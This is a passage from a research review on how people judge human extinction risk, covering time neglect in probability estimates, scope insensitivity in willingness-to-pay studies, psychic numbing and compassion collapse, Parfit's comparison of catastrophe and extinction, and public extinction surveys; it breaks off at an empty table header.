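The median for 500 years was 20 times the median for 50, so most people did not ignore the length of the period. However, each person answered all three questions and could see that the answers should differ. Asking a separate group about each period would be a harder test.

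The three medians are consistent with each other, but only if the yearly risk changes over time. Someone who held all three would expect a yearly risk of about 1 in 5,000 for the first 50 years, 1 in 1,200 for the next 50, and 1 in 2,300 for the 400 after that. They might expect climate change or new weapons to become most dangerous late in this century, for example. Estimates would be incoherent only if they fell as the period grew longer, such as from 5 percent over 100 years to 3 percent over 500.

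Perhaps few participants had such a detailed forecast in mind. Hardly anyone typed a number between 0 and 1, so many probably rounded. Someone who believes in a constant risk of 0.4 percent per half-century would type 0, 1 and 4, and seem to expect the risk to increase. Rounding to whole numbers can't fully explain the medians, because even 1.5 percent over 50 years implies only 3 percent over 100. But people also like round numbers such as 5, 10 and 20. Participants' median confidence in their 50-year answers was 80 out of 100, yet 49 people volunteered in their comments that they rarely or never thought about human extinction.

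The means seem to point the other way. At a constant rate, 8 percent over 50 years implies 57 percent over 500, about twice the mean that people gave. But a mean can fall short like this even if everyone compounds correctly. If 92 of 100 people are sure that humanity will survive and 8 are sure that it will die out within a decade, the mean is 8 percent for any period longer than a decade, although nobody has made an arithmetic error. Medians are more informative here. If all the participants believed in constant rates, even different ones, the same person would be in the middle each time, and the medians would follow the compounding formula, apart from rounding.

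The participants' risk estimates were only weakly related to how much they wanted the government to do. On a scale from 0 to 10, the median rating was 2.5 for the priority the government gives to preventing extinction and 6.2 for the priority it should give. The correlation between the second rating and the estimated risk was 0.18 or 0.19 for each of the three periods. Teaching people to compound yearly risks correctly might therefore raise their estimates without much increasing their support for prevention.

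Neglect of time is easier to see in the public survey for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), a 2022 project in which specialists and superforecasters also estimated global risks. The public's median probability that nuclear war would cause human extinction was 1 percent by 2030, 1 percent by 2050 and 2 percent by 2100. Taken literally, these medians imply no risk between 2030 and 2050. Counting from 2022, a constant yearly risk that added up to 1 percent by 2030 would reach about 3.5 percent by 2050 and 9 percent by 2100.

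These answers could be too low for 2100 or equally too high for 2030. If 2 percent by 2100 is right and the rate is constant, the figure for 2030 should be about 0.2 percent, a fifth of what the public gave. Ignoring time can therefore make people overestimate a danger as well as underestimate it. They will underestimate the risk for the century if they use a yearly figure for it, and overestimate the risk for the next few years if they use the figure for the century. Superforecasters' medians on the same question rose much more steeply, from 0.001 percent by 2030 to 0.074 percent by 2100.

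Many people probably used 1 percent to mean "very unlikely" and did not adjust it for an extra 20 years. Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 could also have given people reason to think that nuclear war was unusually likely in the next few years, but this would hardly explain why the risk should vanish in the 2030s and 2040s and then return. People were able to give smaller numbers, as the public's median for extinction caused by AI was 0.001 percent by 2030. That median rose to 1 percent by 2050 and 2 percent by 2100, which makes sense if people thought that AI was harmless at the time but would become dangerous later.

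## Does willingness to pay rise with the size of the loss prevented?

Someone who adds up yearly risks correctly may still give a large loss too little weight. The imaginary resident who would pay the same to repair a dam whether it threatened 8,000 people or eight is an example. Psychologists call this scope insensitivity, or scope neglect. Much of the evidence comes from surveys that ask people how much they would pay to prevent a loss.

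### Putting a price on what nobody sells

Economists use contingent valuation to estimate the value of public goods that have no market price, such as clean air or the survival of a rare bird. An interviewer describes a programme that would protect the good and how people would pay for it, such as through a tax or a water bill, then asks each person for the most they would pay, which is called their willingness to pay. *Valuing Drinking Water Risk Reductions Using the Contingent Valuation Method* (Mitchell and Carson, 1986) explains that the method gets its name because the answers are contingent on what the scenario tells people, and that a different kind of bill could produce different amounts.

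Contingent valuation became important in court after the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled about 11 million gallons of crude oil in Alaska in 1989. That same year, a US appeals court broadened the damages that polluters could owe to people who cared about a damaged place but would never visit it. Contingent valuation was the obvious way to estimate such losses, so Exxon hired economists to investigate whether it worked. In 1993, an expert panel appointed by a US government agency concluded that the method could be reliable enough for the courts if researchers followed certain practices. The OECD attributes much of the method's later growth to that conclusion.

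### Two thousand birds or two hundred thousand

The most famous of the Exxon-funded experiments is the bird study by Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues (1992), in *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation*. At two shopping malls in suburban Atlanta, 1,205 people filled in a questionnaire about migrating waterfowl that die when they land on ponds of waste oil. The questionnaire described new regulations that would require covers for the ponds. Each person saw only one of three versions, in which the covers would save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds a year.

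The average offers were $80, $78 and $88, and the median was $25 in all three groups. Saving a hundred times as many birds raised the average by 10 percent. Desvousges and colleagues concluded that the method was not accurate enough to use for charging polluters.

The economist Richard Carson, who has defended contingent valuation for decades, criticized the experiment in *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope* (1997). The questionnaires also described the three numbers as "much less than 1%", "less than 1%" and "about 2%" of the bird population. People who care about the species more than about individual birds could reasonably see little difference, since none of these losses would endanger it. A few very large answers also distorted the averages. Without those answers, offers did rise with the share of birds saved, but people offered only about a third more to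 save 2 percent of the population than to save almost none.

The psychologists David Schkade and John Payne gave the same questionnaire to 87 people and asked them to think aloud as they answered. The average offers for the three numbers of birds were $84, $62 and $122, which showed no clear pattern. Without the two largest answers, the averages were $54, $62 and $88, and Carson's statistical model of the data implies that offers roughly double when the number of birds rises a hundredfold. The number of birds therefore probably has a weak effect on what people offer.

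### What people ought to pay

Economic theory does not determine how much more people should pay to save 200,000 birds than to save 2,000. Extra units of a good may matter less than the first ones. A family in Toronto may badly want one clean lake to swim in but care little about a hundredth. In a Californian survey that Carson describes, people valued a first rise in the level of Mono Lake highly and a second rise even more, but a third much less. This was reasonable, because the third rise would have toppled many of the lake's famous rock towers.

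Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade (1999), in *Economic Preferences or Attitude Expressions*, doubt that considerations like these explain the general pattern. The sums people offer are too small for them to have run out of money, and reminding them of similar goods they already have does not change their answers much. They also doubt that cleaning a few of Ontario's lakes would satisfy the public's demand for clean lakes.

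The theory is much more definite about small cuts in a person's own risk of death. Suppose a woman with wealth *w* has a chance *p* of dying this year. Let *u*(*w*) be how much she values being alive with that wealth, and assume for simplicity that money is worth nothing to her once she is dead. The most she should pay to cut her risk by δ is the amount *c* that leaves her no better or worse off:

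(1 − *p* + δ) × *u*(*w* − *c*) = (1 − *p*) × *u*(*w*).

When δ is small, this gives

*c* ≈ δ × *u*(*w*) / ((1 − *p*) × *u*′(*w*)),

where *u*′(*w*) is the value to her of one more dollar. Nothing on the right except δ depends on the size of the cut, so her payment should be almost proportional to it. If she would pay $20 to remove a risk of 1 in 100,000, she should pay nearly $200 to remove a risk of 10 in 100,000. The rule breaks down for large risks. By the same proportion she would owe $20,000 for removing a risk of 1 in 100, and long before that point the payments would make her noticeably poorer.

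### Drinking water in Herrin, Illinois

In 1985 Robert Mitchell and Richard Carson tested how people in Herrin, an Illinois town of about ten thousand, respond to a cancer risk from their drinking water. Chlorine makes drinking water much safer, but it also creates chemicals called trihalomethanes, which may cause a few cancers 20 or 30 years later. The town could remove most of these chemicals with carbon filters if households paid higher water bills.

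Carson and Mitchell (2000), in *Public Preferences Toward Environmental Risks*, took care to make the numbers meaningful. Interviewers spent about half an hour with each of 237 residents. They showed the risk on a chart alongside more familiar ones and expressed it as a number of cigarettes smoked. For example, a cut of 2.43 deaths per 100,000 people a year was equivalent to smoking 54 fewer cigarettes in a lifetime. A random half of the residents valued three small reductions in risk, and the other half valued three larger ones.

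| Deaths prevented per 100,000 people a year | Group | Average yearly offer per household | Offer divided by deaths prevented | Offered nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | Small cuts | $3.78 | $95 | 87% |
| 0.43 | Small cuts | $11.37 | $26 | 66% |
| 1.33 | Small cuts | $23.73 | $18 | 42% |
| 2.43 | Larger cuts | $15.23 | $6 | 58% |
| 4.43 | Larger cuts | $26.25 | $6 | 39% |
| 8.93 | Larger cuts | $44.27 | $5 | 20% |

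The people of Herrin offered more money for larger cuts in risk, but not proportionally more. The largest cut was 223 times the smallest and drew about 12 times as much money. If offers had been proportional, the fourth column would show the same figure in every row. Carson and Mitchell agree that theory predicts near-proportional payments over small changes in risk. They found roughly that pattern for the larger cuts but not for the smaller ones. After some adjustments, the answers imply that saving one life is worth $3.5 million for the smallest cut and $0.11 million for the largest.

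Residents also responded to how a cut ranked among the three they saw. Those for whom 1.33 was the largest cut offered $23.73 for it, while those for whom 2.43 was the smallest offered $15.23, although the 2.43 cut would prevent nearly twice as many deaths. Carson and Mitchell interpret this as strategic behavior. The town would install only one filter system, so residents may have exaggerated what they would pay for the version they wanted. A simpler possibility is that residents had little idea what any of these cuts was worth in dollars and offered more for whichever looked big beside the others.

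Kahneman and colleagues cite this experiment as one in which a 600-fold increase in risk only quadrupled the payment. They took the risks to be 0.004 and 2.43 deaths per 1,000, but the original table gives 0.04 and 2.43 per 100,000, which is a 61-fold increase. They therefore overstated the increase in risk about tenfold, though a fourfold increase in payment is still far too small.

### Why size counts for so little

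Kahneman and colleagues believe that people value a large group by picturing a typical member of it. The story about the ponds probably makes people picture an exhausted bird, soaked in black oil and unable to escape. They respond to that image, which is the same whether 2,000 birds die or 200,000. People make a similar mistake when they look back on a painful medical procedure. They judge it by a representative moment and give little weight to how long it lasted. Adding a few minutes of milder pain at the end can make them remember the whole procedure as less bad. If people think about global catastrophe in this way, they may picture a single ruined city, an image that would fit a war that killed a million people equally well.

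Daniel Kahneman and the economist Jack Knetsch had earlier suggested that people who answer these surveys are buying moral satisfaction, the good feeling of contributing to a worthy cause. A small cause may provide as much of it as a large one. In their telephone survey, one group offered an average of $136 for a broad package of environmental services. A second group offered $152 for better disaster preparedness, which was part of that package, and a third offered $123 for rescue equipment and personnel, which were part of disaster preparedness. But when the first group divided up their $136, they assigned only $14 to rescue equipment and personnel.

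Carson replies that the first group had little reason to think that "environmental services" included the disaster preparations that interviewers described at length to the second. He also expects people to offer less for any one good when they are paying for others at the same time. As for moral satisfaction, economists generally do not mind why people want something as long as they would really pay for it. That position is reasonable for a court setting damages, but it is less helpful for judging whether people give enough weight to large losses, because someone paying for a good feeling may not have considered the size of the loss. The results from Herrin count against the strongest version of the theory. If people wanted only to feel that they had contributed, the smallest cut should have satisfied them almost as well as the largest, but 87 percent offered nothing for the smallest cut.

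A more general explanation is that people use dollars to express how strongly they feel. Kahneman and colleagues report a study in which 1,441 visitors to a San Francisco museum judged some of 37 public issues, such as the threat to peregrine falcons from pollution. Some visitors said what they would pay, while others rated the issue's importance, their political support for a solution, or the satisfaction they would get from contributing. The ranking of the issues by average payment closely matched the other three rankings, with correlations between 0.76 and 0.84. We should expect this if all four questions measure the same attitude. People may feel somewhat more strongly about 200,000 birds than about 2,000, but hardly anyone can feel a hundred times as strongly.

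The second experiment by Desvousges and colleagues, on preventing damage from oil spills, suggests that some people state amounts they would not really pay. Asked to say yes or no to paying $1,000, 34 percent said yes, but only 3 percent wrote $1,000 or more when asked to name their own amount. Many of those who said yes were probably expressing support for the cause.

Attitudes also depend on what people compare a problem with. In one experiment that Kahneman and colleagues describe, 100 people rated the importance of damage to coral reefs and of a cancer that mainly affects the elderly. The reefs scored higher than the cancer in people's first ratings (3.78 to 3.24), but lower in the ratings they gave after considering the other problem (3.62 to 4.26). People seem to have first judged the reefs as an environmental problem and the cancer as a health problem, and to have asked which category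 mattered more only when they compared the two directly. A survey about a single danger may likewise show only how people rank it among similar dangers.

### How much sensitivity is enough?

Carson lists more than 30 studies since the mid-1980s in which separate groups valued different amounts of a good and the differences in their offers were statistically significant. He found only a handful of studies that did not clearly show an effect, and blamed most of the failures on small samples, poor descriptions, or hurried interviews by telephone or in shopping malls. In one case, people offered less to preserve all of Kentucky's horse farms than to preserve 75 percent of them, probably because they did not believe anyone could preserve them all.

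His list disproves the claim that people ignore size completely. But it includes the Herrin study and his own reanalysis of the think-aloud experiment with birds, in which offers were far from proportional to the size of the loss. An effect can be statistically significant and still be tiny. Critics therefore began to ask whether people's sensitivity is "adequate", and the two sides still disagree about how to define that.

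One proposed check is an adding-up test, in which the amount people will pay for two lakes should equal what they will pay for the first plus what they will pay for the second once they have the first. Kahneman and colleagues think surveys will rarely pass this test, while Carson objects that it depends on assumptions unlikely to hold for most public goods. The meta-analysis *Do Contingent Valuation Estimations Pass a 'Scope' Test* also found that such tests are sensitive to their assumptions, and proposed judging the survey method by the pattern across many studies. Carson considers that pattern encouraging for visibility in national parks, where payments varied systematically with the size of the improvement.

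A simpler measure is scope elasticity, the percentage by which payment rises when the amount of the good rises by 1 percent. If the elasticity *e* is constant, multiplying the amount by *k* multiplies the payment by *k*ᵉ.

| Scope elasticity | Increase in payment for 100 times as much |
|---|---|
| 0.02 (average offers in the bird study) | 1.1 times |
| 0.1 | 1.6 times |
| 0.2 | 2.5 times |
| 0.5 | 10 times |
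| 1 (proportional) | 100 times |

Burrows, Newman and colleagues (2017), in *Do contingent valuation estimates of willingness to pay for non-use environmental goods*, reviewed 111 studies of environmental benefits that people value without using them. Only 21 allowed a suitable calculation of elasticity, which measures how willingness to pay changes with the size of the benefit. Elasticity was below 0.2 in 12 of the 21 and above 0.5 in only three. They infer that moral satisfaction, which economists call "warm glow", accounts for an important part of these payments. However, elasticity would also be low if people valued the first wetland far more than the tenth, so the figures do not rule out other explanations.

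Defenders of the method have continued to reply. Critics had called the effect in one study by Chapman, Bishop and colleagues significant but too small. The group replied in *On the adequacy of scope test results* (2016) that the critics had misread it. Whitehead's *Review of Contingent Valuation of Environmental Goods* updates an earlier response to the 2017 book that contains the review by Burrows and colleagues, and mentions plans for another book that would answer the 2017 one more fully.

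There is less disagreement about risks of illness and death, where theory predicts that payments should rise almost in proportion to the reduction in risk. Herrera-Araujo, Rheinberger and Hammitt (2022) write in *Valuing non-marginal changes in mortality and morbidity risk* that many surveys of these risks still show too little sensitivity. They suggest that the reductions may be too small to mean anything to people. If that is the main cause, people might be more sensitive to differences in the risk of global catastrophe, since the probabilities that specialists debate are often one percent or more.

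### Seeing one size or several

People respond more to size when they can compare several sizes. Carson reports that researchers almost always find an effect of size when the same person values different amounts, and takes this as evidence that people understand the question. Kahneman and colleagues reply that the comparison draws attention to the number and gives people a way to tell whether it is large. Someone who reads only that 20,000 birds die each year has no other number to compare it with.

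Herrin residents' offers can be compared both within each group and between the two groups, which gives a rough idea of how much the results differ. Each resident saw three cuts. Between the smallest and the largest, the average offers imply an elasticity of 0.52 in one group and 0.82 in the other. Comparing the two groups' offers for cuts of the same rank (smallest with smallest, and so on) gives only 0.33 to 0.36. Residents apparently noticed that one cut was bigger than another on the same chart, but had a weaker sense of how big any of them was.

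Even when people notice the size of a loss, they may not combine it correctly with their other concerns. Kahneman and Ilana Ritov asked people how much of a $40 contribution to an environmental fund they would divert to restoring various species, whose numbers had fallen by different amounts. Suppose someone would give $10 to reverse a certain decline in dolphins and $2 to reverse the same decline in snails. If the decline were twice as large, one might expect both amounts to double, to $20 and $4. The actual pattern was more like adding $3 to each, giving $13 and $5. The participants seem to have added the size of the loss to how much they cared about the species, when they should have multiplied the two.

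### From birds to billions

Nobody in these surveys was valuing anything close to a global catastrophe. There is no good reason to extrapolate the elasticity of 0.2 that far, which would imply that people would pay only four times as much to prevent a disaster that killed a thousand times as many. Willingness to pay is also a poor measure of very large losses because people have limited money. Someone who would give $100 to prevent 1,000 deaths would need $800 million to give in proportion for eight billion, so their offer has to level off even if they understand the difference perfectly. Researchers would learn more by asking how people would divide a fixed budget between disasters of different sizes, or how bad they think each would be.

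Self-interest is a fairer standard when the probabilities are low. Consider a disaster with a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening this year. If it would kill a tenth of humanity, preventing it would cut the average person's own risk of death by 1 in 100,000, which is similar to the cuts in Herrin. If it would kill everyone, the cut would be 1 in 10,000. A purely selfish person should therefore pay almost ten times as much to prevent the second disaster, and someone who cared about other people would have further reasons to do so. With an elasticity of 0.35, about what the comparison between the Herrin groups suggests, the selfish person would pay little more than twice as much and so would undervalue preventing the larger loss.

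An outsider's low offer to prevent extinction would not show that she thinks extinction unlikely, since she could still agree with specialists about the probability of every catastrophe on their list. A low offer can also have other causes, such as doubt that the plan will work. People seem to have doubted that all of Kentucky's horse farms could be saved, and someone who is very worried about engineered pandemics may still pay nothing for a programme she expects to fail.

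Specialists may be as insensitive to scope as anyone else when they see a single number. But their work often requires them to compare disasters that kill millions with ones that kill billions, much as each resident of Herrin compared three cuts on one chart. Making these comparisons could lead specialists to care more than outsiders do about the largest losses, even if both groups thought those losses equally likely.

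## Why do larger death tolls not bring more concern?

The amount people offer to pay depends partly on their budgets and on whether they trust the plan. Psychologists have also tried to measure concern for victims more directly. They ask people how they feel about one victim or many, how much good a rescue would do, or how much of a small sum they would give away.

Concern can fail to keep pace with the number of victims in two ways. In psychic numbing, each added victim raises concern by less than the one before. In compassion collapse, total concern falls as the number of victims grows. If a flood's death toll is revised from 1,000 to 2,000, a newspaper reader experiencing psychic numbing becomes slightly more concerned, while one experiencing compassion collapse becomes less concerned. *Escaping Affect* (Cameron and Payne, 2011) points out that some researchers use "collapse" even when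 concern merely fails to rise.

### The shape of concern

Slovic, Zionts and colleagues (2013), in *Psychic Numbing and Mass Atrocity*, draw four curves for the value of saving lives. They consider two defensible. The first is a straight line, on which every life counts equally and saving *N* lives is worth *N* times as much as saving one. The second bends upwards, because a very large loss can destroy a community as well as its members. The other two describe how they think people actually respond. The curve for psychic numbing keeps rising but flattens, while the curve for compassion collapse peaks at one victim and then falls.

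A simple formula for the numbing curve is

*v*(*N*) = *N*^β,

where β is between 0 and 1. Psychologists use the same formula for the senses. If β is 0.5 for brightness, a light has to be four times as intense to look twice as bright. Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues (1997), in *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life*, cite an experiment in which people judged the size of wars from their death tolls, and β was 0.32. With that value, a war that kills nine times as many people seems about twice as large. (Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues write "three times", which would require a β of 0.5.) But when the experimenters gave the same losses as deaths per day, β rose to 0.99, and people's judgements were almost proportional to the number of deaths. The numbing therefore seems to depend heavily on how people receive the number.

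### Saving the same number from a larger group

If the numbing curve is right, people should value a rescue less when it takes place within a larger tragedy. Imagine two refugee camps, of 11,000 and 250,000 people, where everyone will die without help. With a β of 0.32, saving 4,500 people in the small camp is worth about ten times as much as saving 4,500 in the large one:

(11,000^0.32 − 6,500^0.32) / (250,000^0.32 − 245,500^0.32) ≈ 10.

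In 1994, when more than a million Rwandans had fled to Zaire, Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues asked 54 students about two refugee camps, one small and one large. Clean water would save 4,500 people from cholera in either camp. At first, the students compared each camp only with a transport programme and an employment programme. On a scale from −6 to +6, they gave the small camp an average preference of 0.45 and the large camp −0.20. When the researchers then asked which camp it was better to help, 44 percent chose the small one, although nearly all had just said that the water would save the same number of people in each. A few students mentioned the risk of reinfection, which could be a good reason to distinguish between the camps.

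In a second study, 162 students decided whether to send a water-purification plane that would keep about 1,500 people alive. The plane would meet 45 percent of the need for clean water in a small camp but only 2 percent in a large one. Students would have sent the plane to small camps 93 percent of the time and to large ones 59 percent. These figures leave out students who wrongly believed that the plane would save more people in the small camps.

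*Numbing or sensitization* (Ziano, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) repeated both studies with 4,799 people in the United States and Britain. The result about the plane held up in both attempts, but the better-known result about 4,500 lives reversed in all three attempts, with people preferring to help the larger camp. One possible reason is that the questions about the plane stated the percentage of need the plane would meet, while the other questions left people to work out the proportion themselves. As with the airport safety measure, a high percentage may impress people more than a plain number does.

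A third study by Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues gives the clearest evidence that these judgements depend on the form of the question. They asked 165 students how many lives a treatment would have to save each year to deserve a $10 million grant. About two thirds required more lives saved for diseases that killed more people. Their median requirement was 9,000 lives for a disease with 15,000 deaths a year, and 100,000 for one with 290,000. Yet when the students compared three treatments side by side and saw how many lives each would save, only 16 percent ranked them by the proportion saved.

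In all these studies, people judged how much a rescue was worth rather than how bad a disaster would be. Someone who thinks in proportions could still care a great deal about a global catastrophe, since half of humanity is a large proportion.

### One child or many

The evidence for compassion collapse comes mostly from studies of charitable giving. In work published in 2005, the psychologists Tehila Kogut and Ilana Ritov asked people to contribute to treatment for either one sick child or a group of eight. The total cost was the same, so each dollar given to the group would do eight times as much good. But when people saw the children's names, ages and photographs, they gave far more to the single child and reported more distress.

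Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2007), in *Sympathy and callousness*, gave people who had just finished another experiment the chance to donate up to $5 of their earnings to Save the Children. Those who read about Rokia, a hungry seven-year-old girl in Africa, gave more than twice as much as those who read statistics about millions of hungry people. Another group read both her story and the statistics, and gave less than those who read the story alone. Small and colleagues also found that teaching people about the tendency to give more to identified victims reduced giving to the identified child without increasing giving to anonymous victims.

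The preference for Rokia is an example of the identifiable-victim effect, people's greater willingness to help a particular person than an anonymous one. Because Rokia had a face and a story and was also a single child, the preference can't show the effect of numbers alone. In *Compassion Fade*, Västfjäll, Slovic and colleagues (2014) separated number from identifiability by identifying every child. In one experiment, 107 Swedish students decided how much of 70 crowns to give to one, two or eight children, knowing that one of their decisions would be carried out with real money. In another, 131 students each saw one version of an appeal and said how much they would hypothetically give. Some read that the children were unrelated, and others that they belonged to one family.

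| Children in the appeal | Real donation (crowns) | Hypothetical, unrelated children (crowns) | Hypothetical, one family (crowns) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24.9 | 31.8 | – |
| 2 | 23.4 | 25.9 | 32.9 |
| 8 | 21.3 | 20.0 | 32.1 |

Real donations were 14 percent lower for eight children than for one, a modest decline even though the effect is called a collapse. A separate experiment with real money compared only one child with two, and average donations were 24.5 and 21.5 crowns. That difference is statistically significant only on a one-sided test, which disregards the possibility that people give more to two children. When the children were a family, the decline disappeared, perhaps because people pictured them as a single unit. People might likewise respond more strongly to "the end of humanity" than to "eight billion deaths", but these experiments did not test that.

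Larger studies have found little or no identifiable-victim effect. Maier, Wong and Feldman (2024), in *Revisiting and Rethinking the Identifiable Victim Effect*, repeated the study by Small and colleagues and found no support for the effect. At the upper limit of their 95 percent confidence interval, it would explain only 0.3 percent of the variation in responses. A 2016 meta-analysis by Lee and Feeley combined 41 results from 22 experiments and found an average correlation of only 0.05. Its three most statistically powerful studies all found correlations close to zero, including one of 0.004 with 12,802 participants. When Maier and colleagues reanalysed the meta-analysis data to allow for journals' preference for positive results, the estimated correlation fell to 0.002.

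Kogut and Ritov's result has also failed to replicate. In 2019, researchers asked 1,835 Americans how much of an imaginary $5 they would give to one sick child or to eight. People offered about $3 on average in both cases, whether or not they saw names and photographs. Many chose the full $5, so the $5 limit may have hidden a difference, but people's ratings of their own distress also did not differ between one child and eight.

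In *Helping one or helping many*, a meta-analysis of this research, Butts, Lunt and colleagues (2019) describe demonstrations of compassion fade as common in the literature. They also examined whether the effect depends on the number of victims and on how certain, long-lasting and severe the threat is. But many published studies can report an effect that is weak or absent if researchers rarely publish the studies that fail to find it, as seems to have happened in research on identifiable victims.

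The evidence that concern falls as the number of victims grows is therefore weak. There is better evidence that concern rises much too slowly. The failed replications support this, because people who give $3 for one child and $3 for eight are giving each of the eight an eighth as much. The $5 limit on donations exaggerates the effect, since nobody could have given $24, but people who gave $3 for one child could still have given $4 or $5 for eight.

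### Can people not feel more, or do they avoid it?

Slovic and colleagues attribute both numbing and collapse to the limits of human feeling. They argue that feelings evolved to protect people and their small groups from immediate, visible dangers, and that people cannot feel the difference between one large number of distant strangers and another. They quote the biochemist Albert Szent-Györgyi, who would have risked his life for one suffering man but said of nuclear war, "I am unable to multiply one man's suffering by a hundred million." If they are right, appeals to compassion will fall short for the largest disasters. They recommend rules that do not depend on feeling, such as United Nations investigations that start automatically once the killings in a country reach a set number.

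Cameron and Payne think that people could feel more for large groups but hold their feelings down from the start, because they expect the suffering to be overwhelming or helping to be expensive. Of 22 studies that had found a collapse of compassion, 15 had asked for a donation, which would give people a motive to suppress their feelings. In Cameron and Payne's first experiment, 120 students read about either one child or eight from Darfur, in Sudan. Only the students who expected to be asked for money felt less compassion for eight children than for one. In a second experiment, this drop appeared only in people who were good at controlling their emotions. In a third, it appeared when the researchers told people to suppress their feelings, but not when they told people to let themselves feel.

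Västfjäll and colleagues responded by measuring activity in the facial muscle used to smile. It was strongest when students looked at one child, and weaker when they looked at two or eight. Students with more of this activity donated more, whereas negative feelings did not predict donations. These results fit a loss of pleasant feeling, such as the warmth of helping somebody, better than an escape from distress.

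*Motivated Down-Regulation of Emotion and Compassion Collapse Revisited* (2022) reports a repeat of Cameron and Payne's first experiment with 1,177 Americans. People felt slightly more compassion for eight children than for one, whether or not they expected a request for money. The researchers also found a flaw in the original experiment, which measured compassion partly by asking everyone whether it was appropriate to give money. They treat their result as evidence against the idea that people suppress their feelings. The result counts equally against the idea that compassion peaks at one victim, but it is consistent with compassion that rises with the number of victims and then levels off. They did not repeat the other two experiments, so suppression could still matter for some people. *Compassion fade and the challenge of environmental conservation* argues that limited feeling and deliberate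 avoidance probably both contribute.

If people avoid their feelings about a disaster, they must have some idea of how bad it is, or they would have nothing to avoid. They would also have less reason to avoid those feelings in a survey about the probability of extinction, where no one is asking them for money or help. If people's capacity to feel is limited, they could still judge probabilities accurately, as an actuary can estimate next year's road deaths without grieving for them.

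### Is extinction much worse than near-extinction?

Yudkowsky suggested that extinction triggers a "different mode of thinking", in which people who would never hurt a child say that humanity may not deserve to survive. Most people do not seem to react that way. *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) surveyed 2,507 people in Britain and the United States. In one American sample, 78 percent said that human extinction would be bad, and participants rated the need to prevent it at 6 out of 7 on average.

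Schubert and colleagues were mainly interested in whether people think extinction is uniquely bad. They adapted a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit, which compares three outcomes:

- A: no catastrophe;
- B: a catastrophe that kills 80 percent of the world's population;
- C: a catastrophe that kills everyone.

People who ranked A as best and C as worst then said which difference was greater, the one between A and B or the one between B and C. Parfit had expected most people to choose the difference between A and B, though he himself thought extinction (C) was far worse than a disaster that left survivors (B). The table gives the percentage who agreed with Parfit that the difference between B and C was greater.

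| Version of the question | British public | US public | Oxford students |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further information | 23% | 19% | 37% |
| Victims are zebras | 44% | 35% | – |
| Victims become sterile instead of dying | 47% | 29% | – |
| Reminder of the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% | – |
| Survival leads to a very long and very good future | 77% | 67% | 77% |

Someone who counts every death equally would give the answer in the first row, so it doesn't necessarily show psychic numbing, an inability to feel the difference between 80 percent and 100 percent. In a world of eight billion people, moving from A to B kills 6.4 billion, and moving from B to C kills another 1.6 billion. A person would have to consider something other than the number of deaths to judge the last step greater.

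For Parfit, that something is the future. Let *N* be the present population and *F* the value of everything that humanity would lose by having no future, measured in present deaths. If humanity would certainly recover from B, the step from A to B costs 0.8*N*, while the step from B to C costs 0.2*N* + *F*. The second cost is greater if

*F* > 0.6*N*,

or about 4.8 billion deaths. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has estimated that the future could contain at least 10¹⁶ human lives. With that many, the last step is worse for anyone who gives a future life even one two-millionth of the weight of a present death.

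Many people may reasonably give no weight to the lives of people who would never be born. On one common moral view, extinction is bad because of what it does to the people who die, and nobody is harmed by never being born. Schubert and colleagues asked whether the world becomes better when a happy person comes into existence, and the average answer was 4.45 on a scale from 1 to 7, close to the neutral midpoint. A person who holds this view and judges the step from A to B to be the greater loss is disagreeing with Parfit about ethics, not making an error, and psychologists cannot settle that disagreement by measuring her feelings.

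She might also doubt that the survivors would recover. If B would probably end civilisation for good, the step from A to B causes most of the expected loss of the future, so that step is worse however much she values future people. The basic question did not mention recovery. The reminder of long-term consequences mentioned that recovery was possible, and the version with a very good future stated that it would happen. Some people may therefore have changed their answers because they learned new facts about the scenario, not because they noticed a mistake.

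Schubert and colleagues think that many people overlook the long-term consequences of extinction. Reminding respondents of these consequences roughly doubled the share who found extinction uniquely bad, which suggests that many had not considered them. People who did better on a test of resisting a tempting wrong answer were also more likely to find extinction uniquely bad. This is fair evidence that some of the original answers were hasty. But half of the British respondents and 61 percent of the Americans still disagreed with Parfit after the reminder, and they can hardly have forgotten a future they had just been asked to consider. Telling respondents that the future would be wonderful raised the share further, but this did not correct an error, because nobody knows that it will be. In the American sample that rated how bad extinction would be, people expected the future to be about as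 good as the present.

People who have made reducing existential risk their main cause answer very differently. Schubert and colleagues recruited some of them through social media groups and the newsletter of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources. Of the 28 who answered the basic question after ranking the outcomes as expected, 24 found extinction uniquely bad. This view gives them a reason to choose the cause even if they think extinction no more likely than anyone else does. If future lives count as much as present ones, extinction is, by Bostrom's figure, more than a million times as bad as the deaths of everyone now alive. Two people who agree that the risk is 1 percent could therefore differ by that factor on how much preventing it is worth.

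## How likely does the public say human extinction is?

Researchers have asked the public about human extinction using percentages, odds, words and numbers of years. In one survey the typical answer was a 1 in 15 million chance by 2100, while in another a quarter of people put the chance of extinction within a century at 50 percent or more. If psychological biases make outsiders underestimate the risk, their estimates should be lower than specialists', but whether they are lower depends mostly on how researchers ask the question.

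### The surveys

In early 2013, Randle and Eckersley asked 2,073 adults in four countries how likely it was that humans would be wiped out in the next 100 years (*Public perceptions of future threats to humanity and different societal responses*, 2015). Overall, 24 percent put the chance at 50 percent or more, with national shares ranging from 19 percent in Britain to 30 percent in the United States. Randle and Eckersley called these probabilities surprisingly high.

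Other surveys produced much lower figures. The XPT's public sample was 912 college graduates, mostly from Britain and the United States. Their median probability of extinction by 2100 was 5 percent, with extinction defined as fewer than 5,000 people surviving. *Beliefs about the end of humanity*, by Coleman and colleagues, also found a median of 5 percent among Americans for extinction this century. The 2018 survey on Mechanical Turk found the same median for the next 100 years.

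The polling company YouGov has mostly avoided asking for percentages. In January 2022, it asked British adults how many years it would take for humans to die out (YouGov, 2022). In April 2023, it gave Americans a choice of answers in words, such as "somewhat likely". In *End of world beliefs are common*, Billet, White and colleagues (2026) studied whether Americans think the world will end in their lifetime. In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, Jain (2026) reports a poll that covers only extinction caused by AI.

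| Survey | Who answered | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
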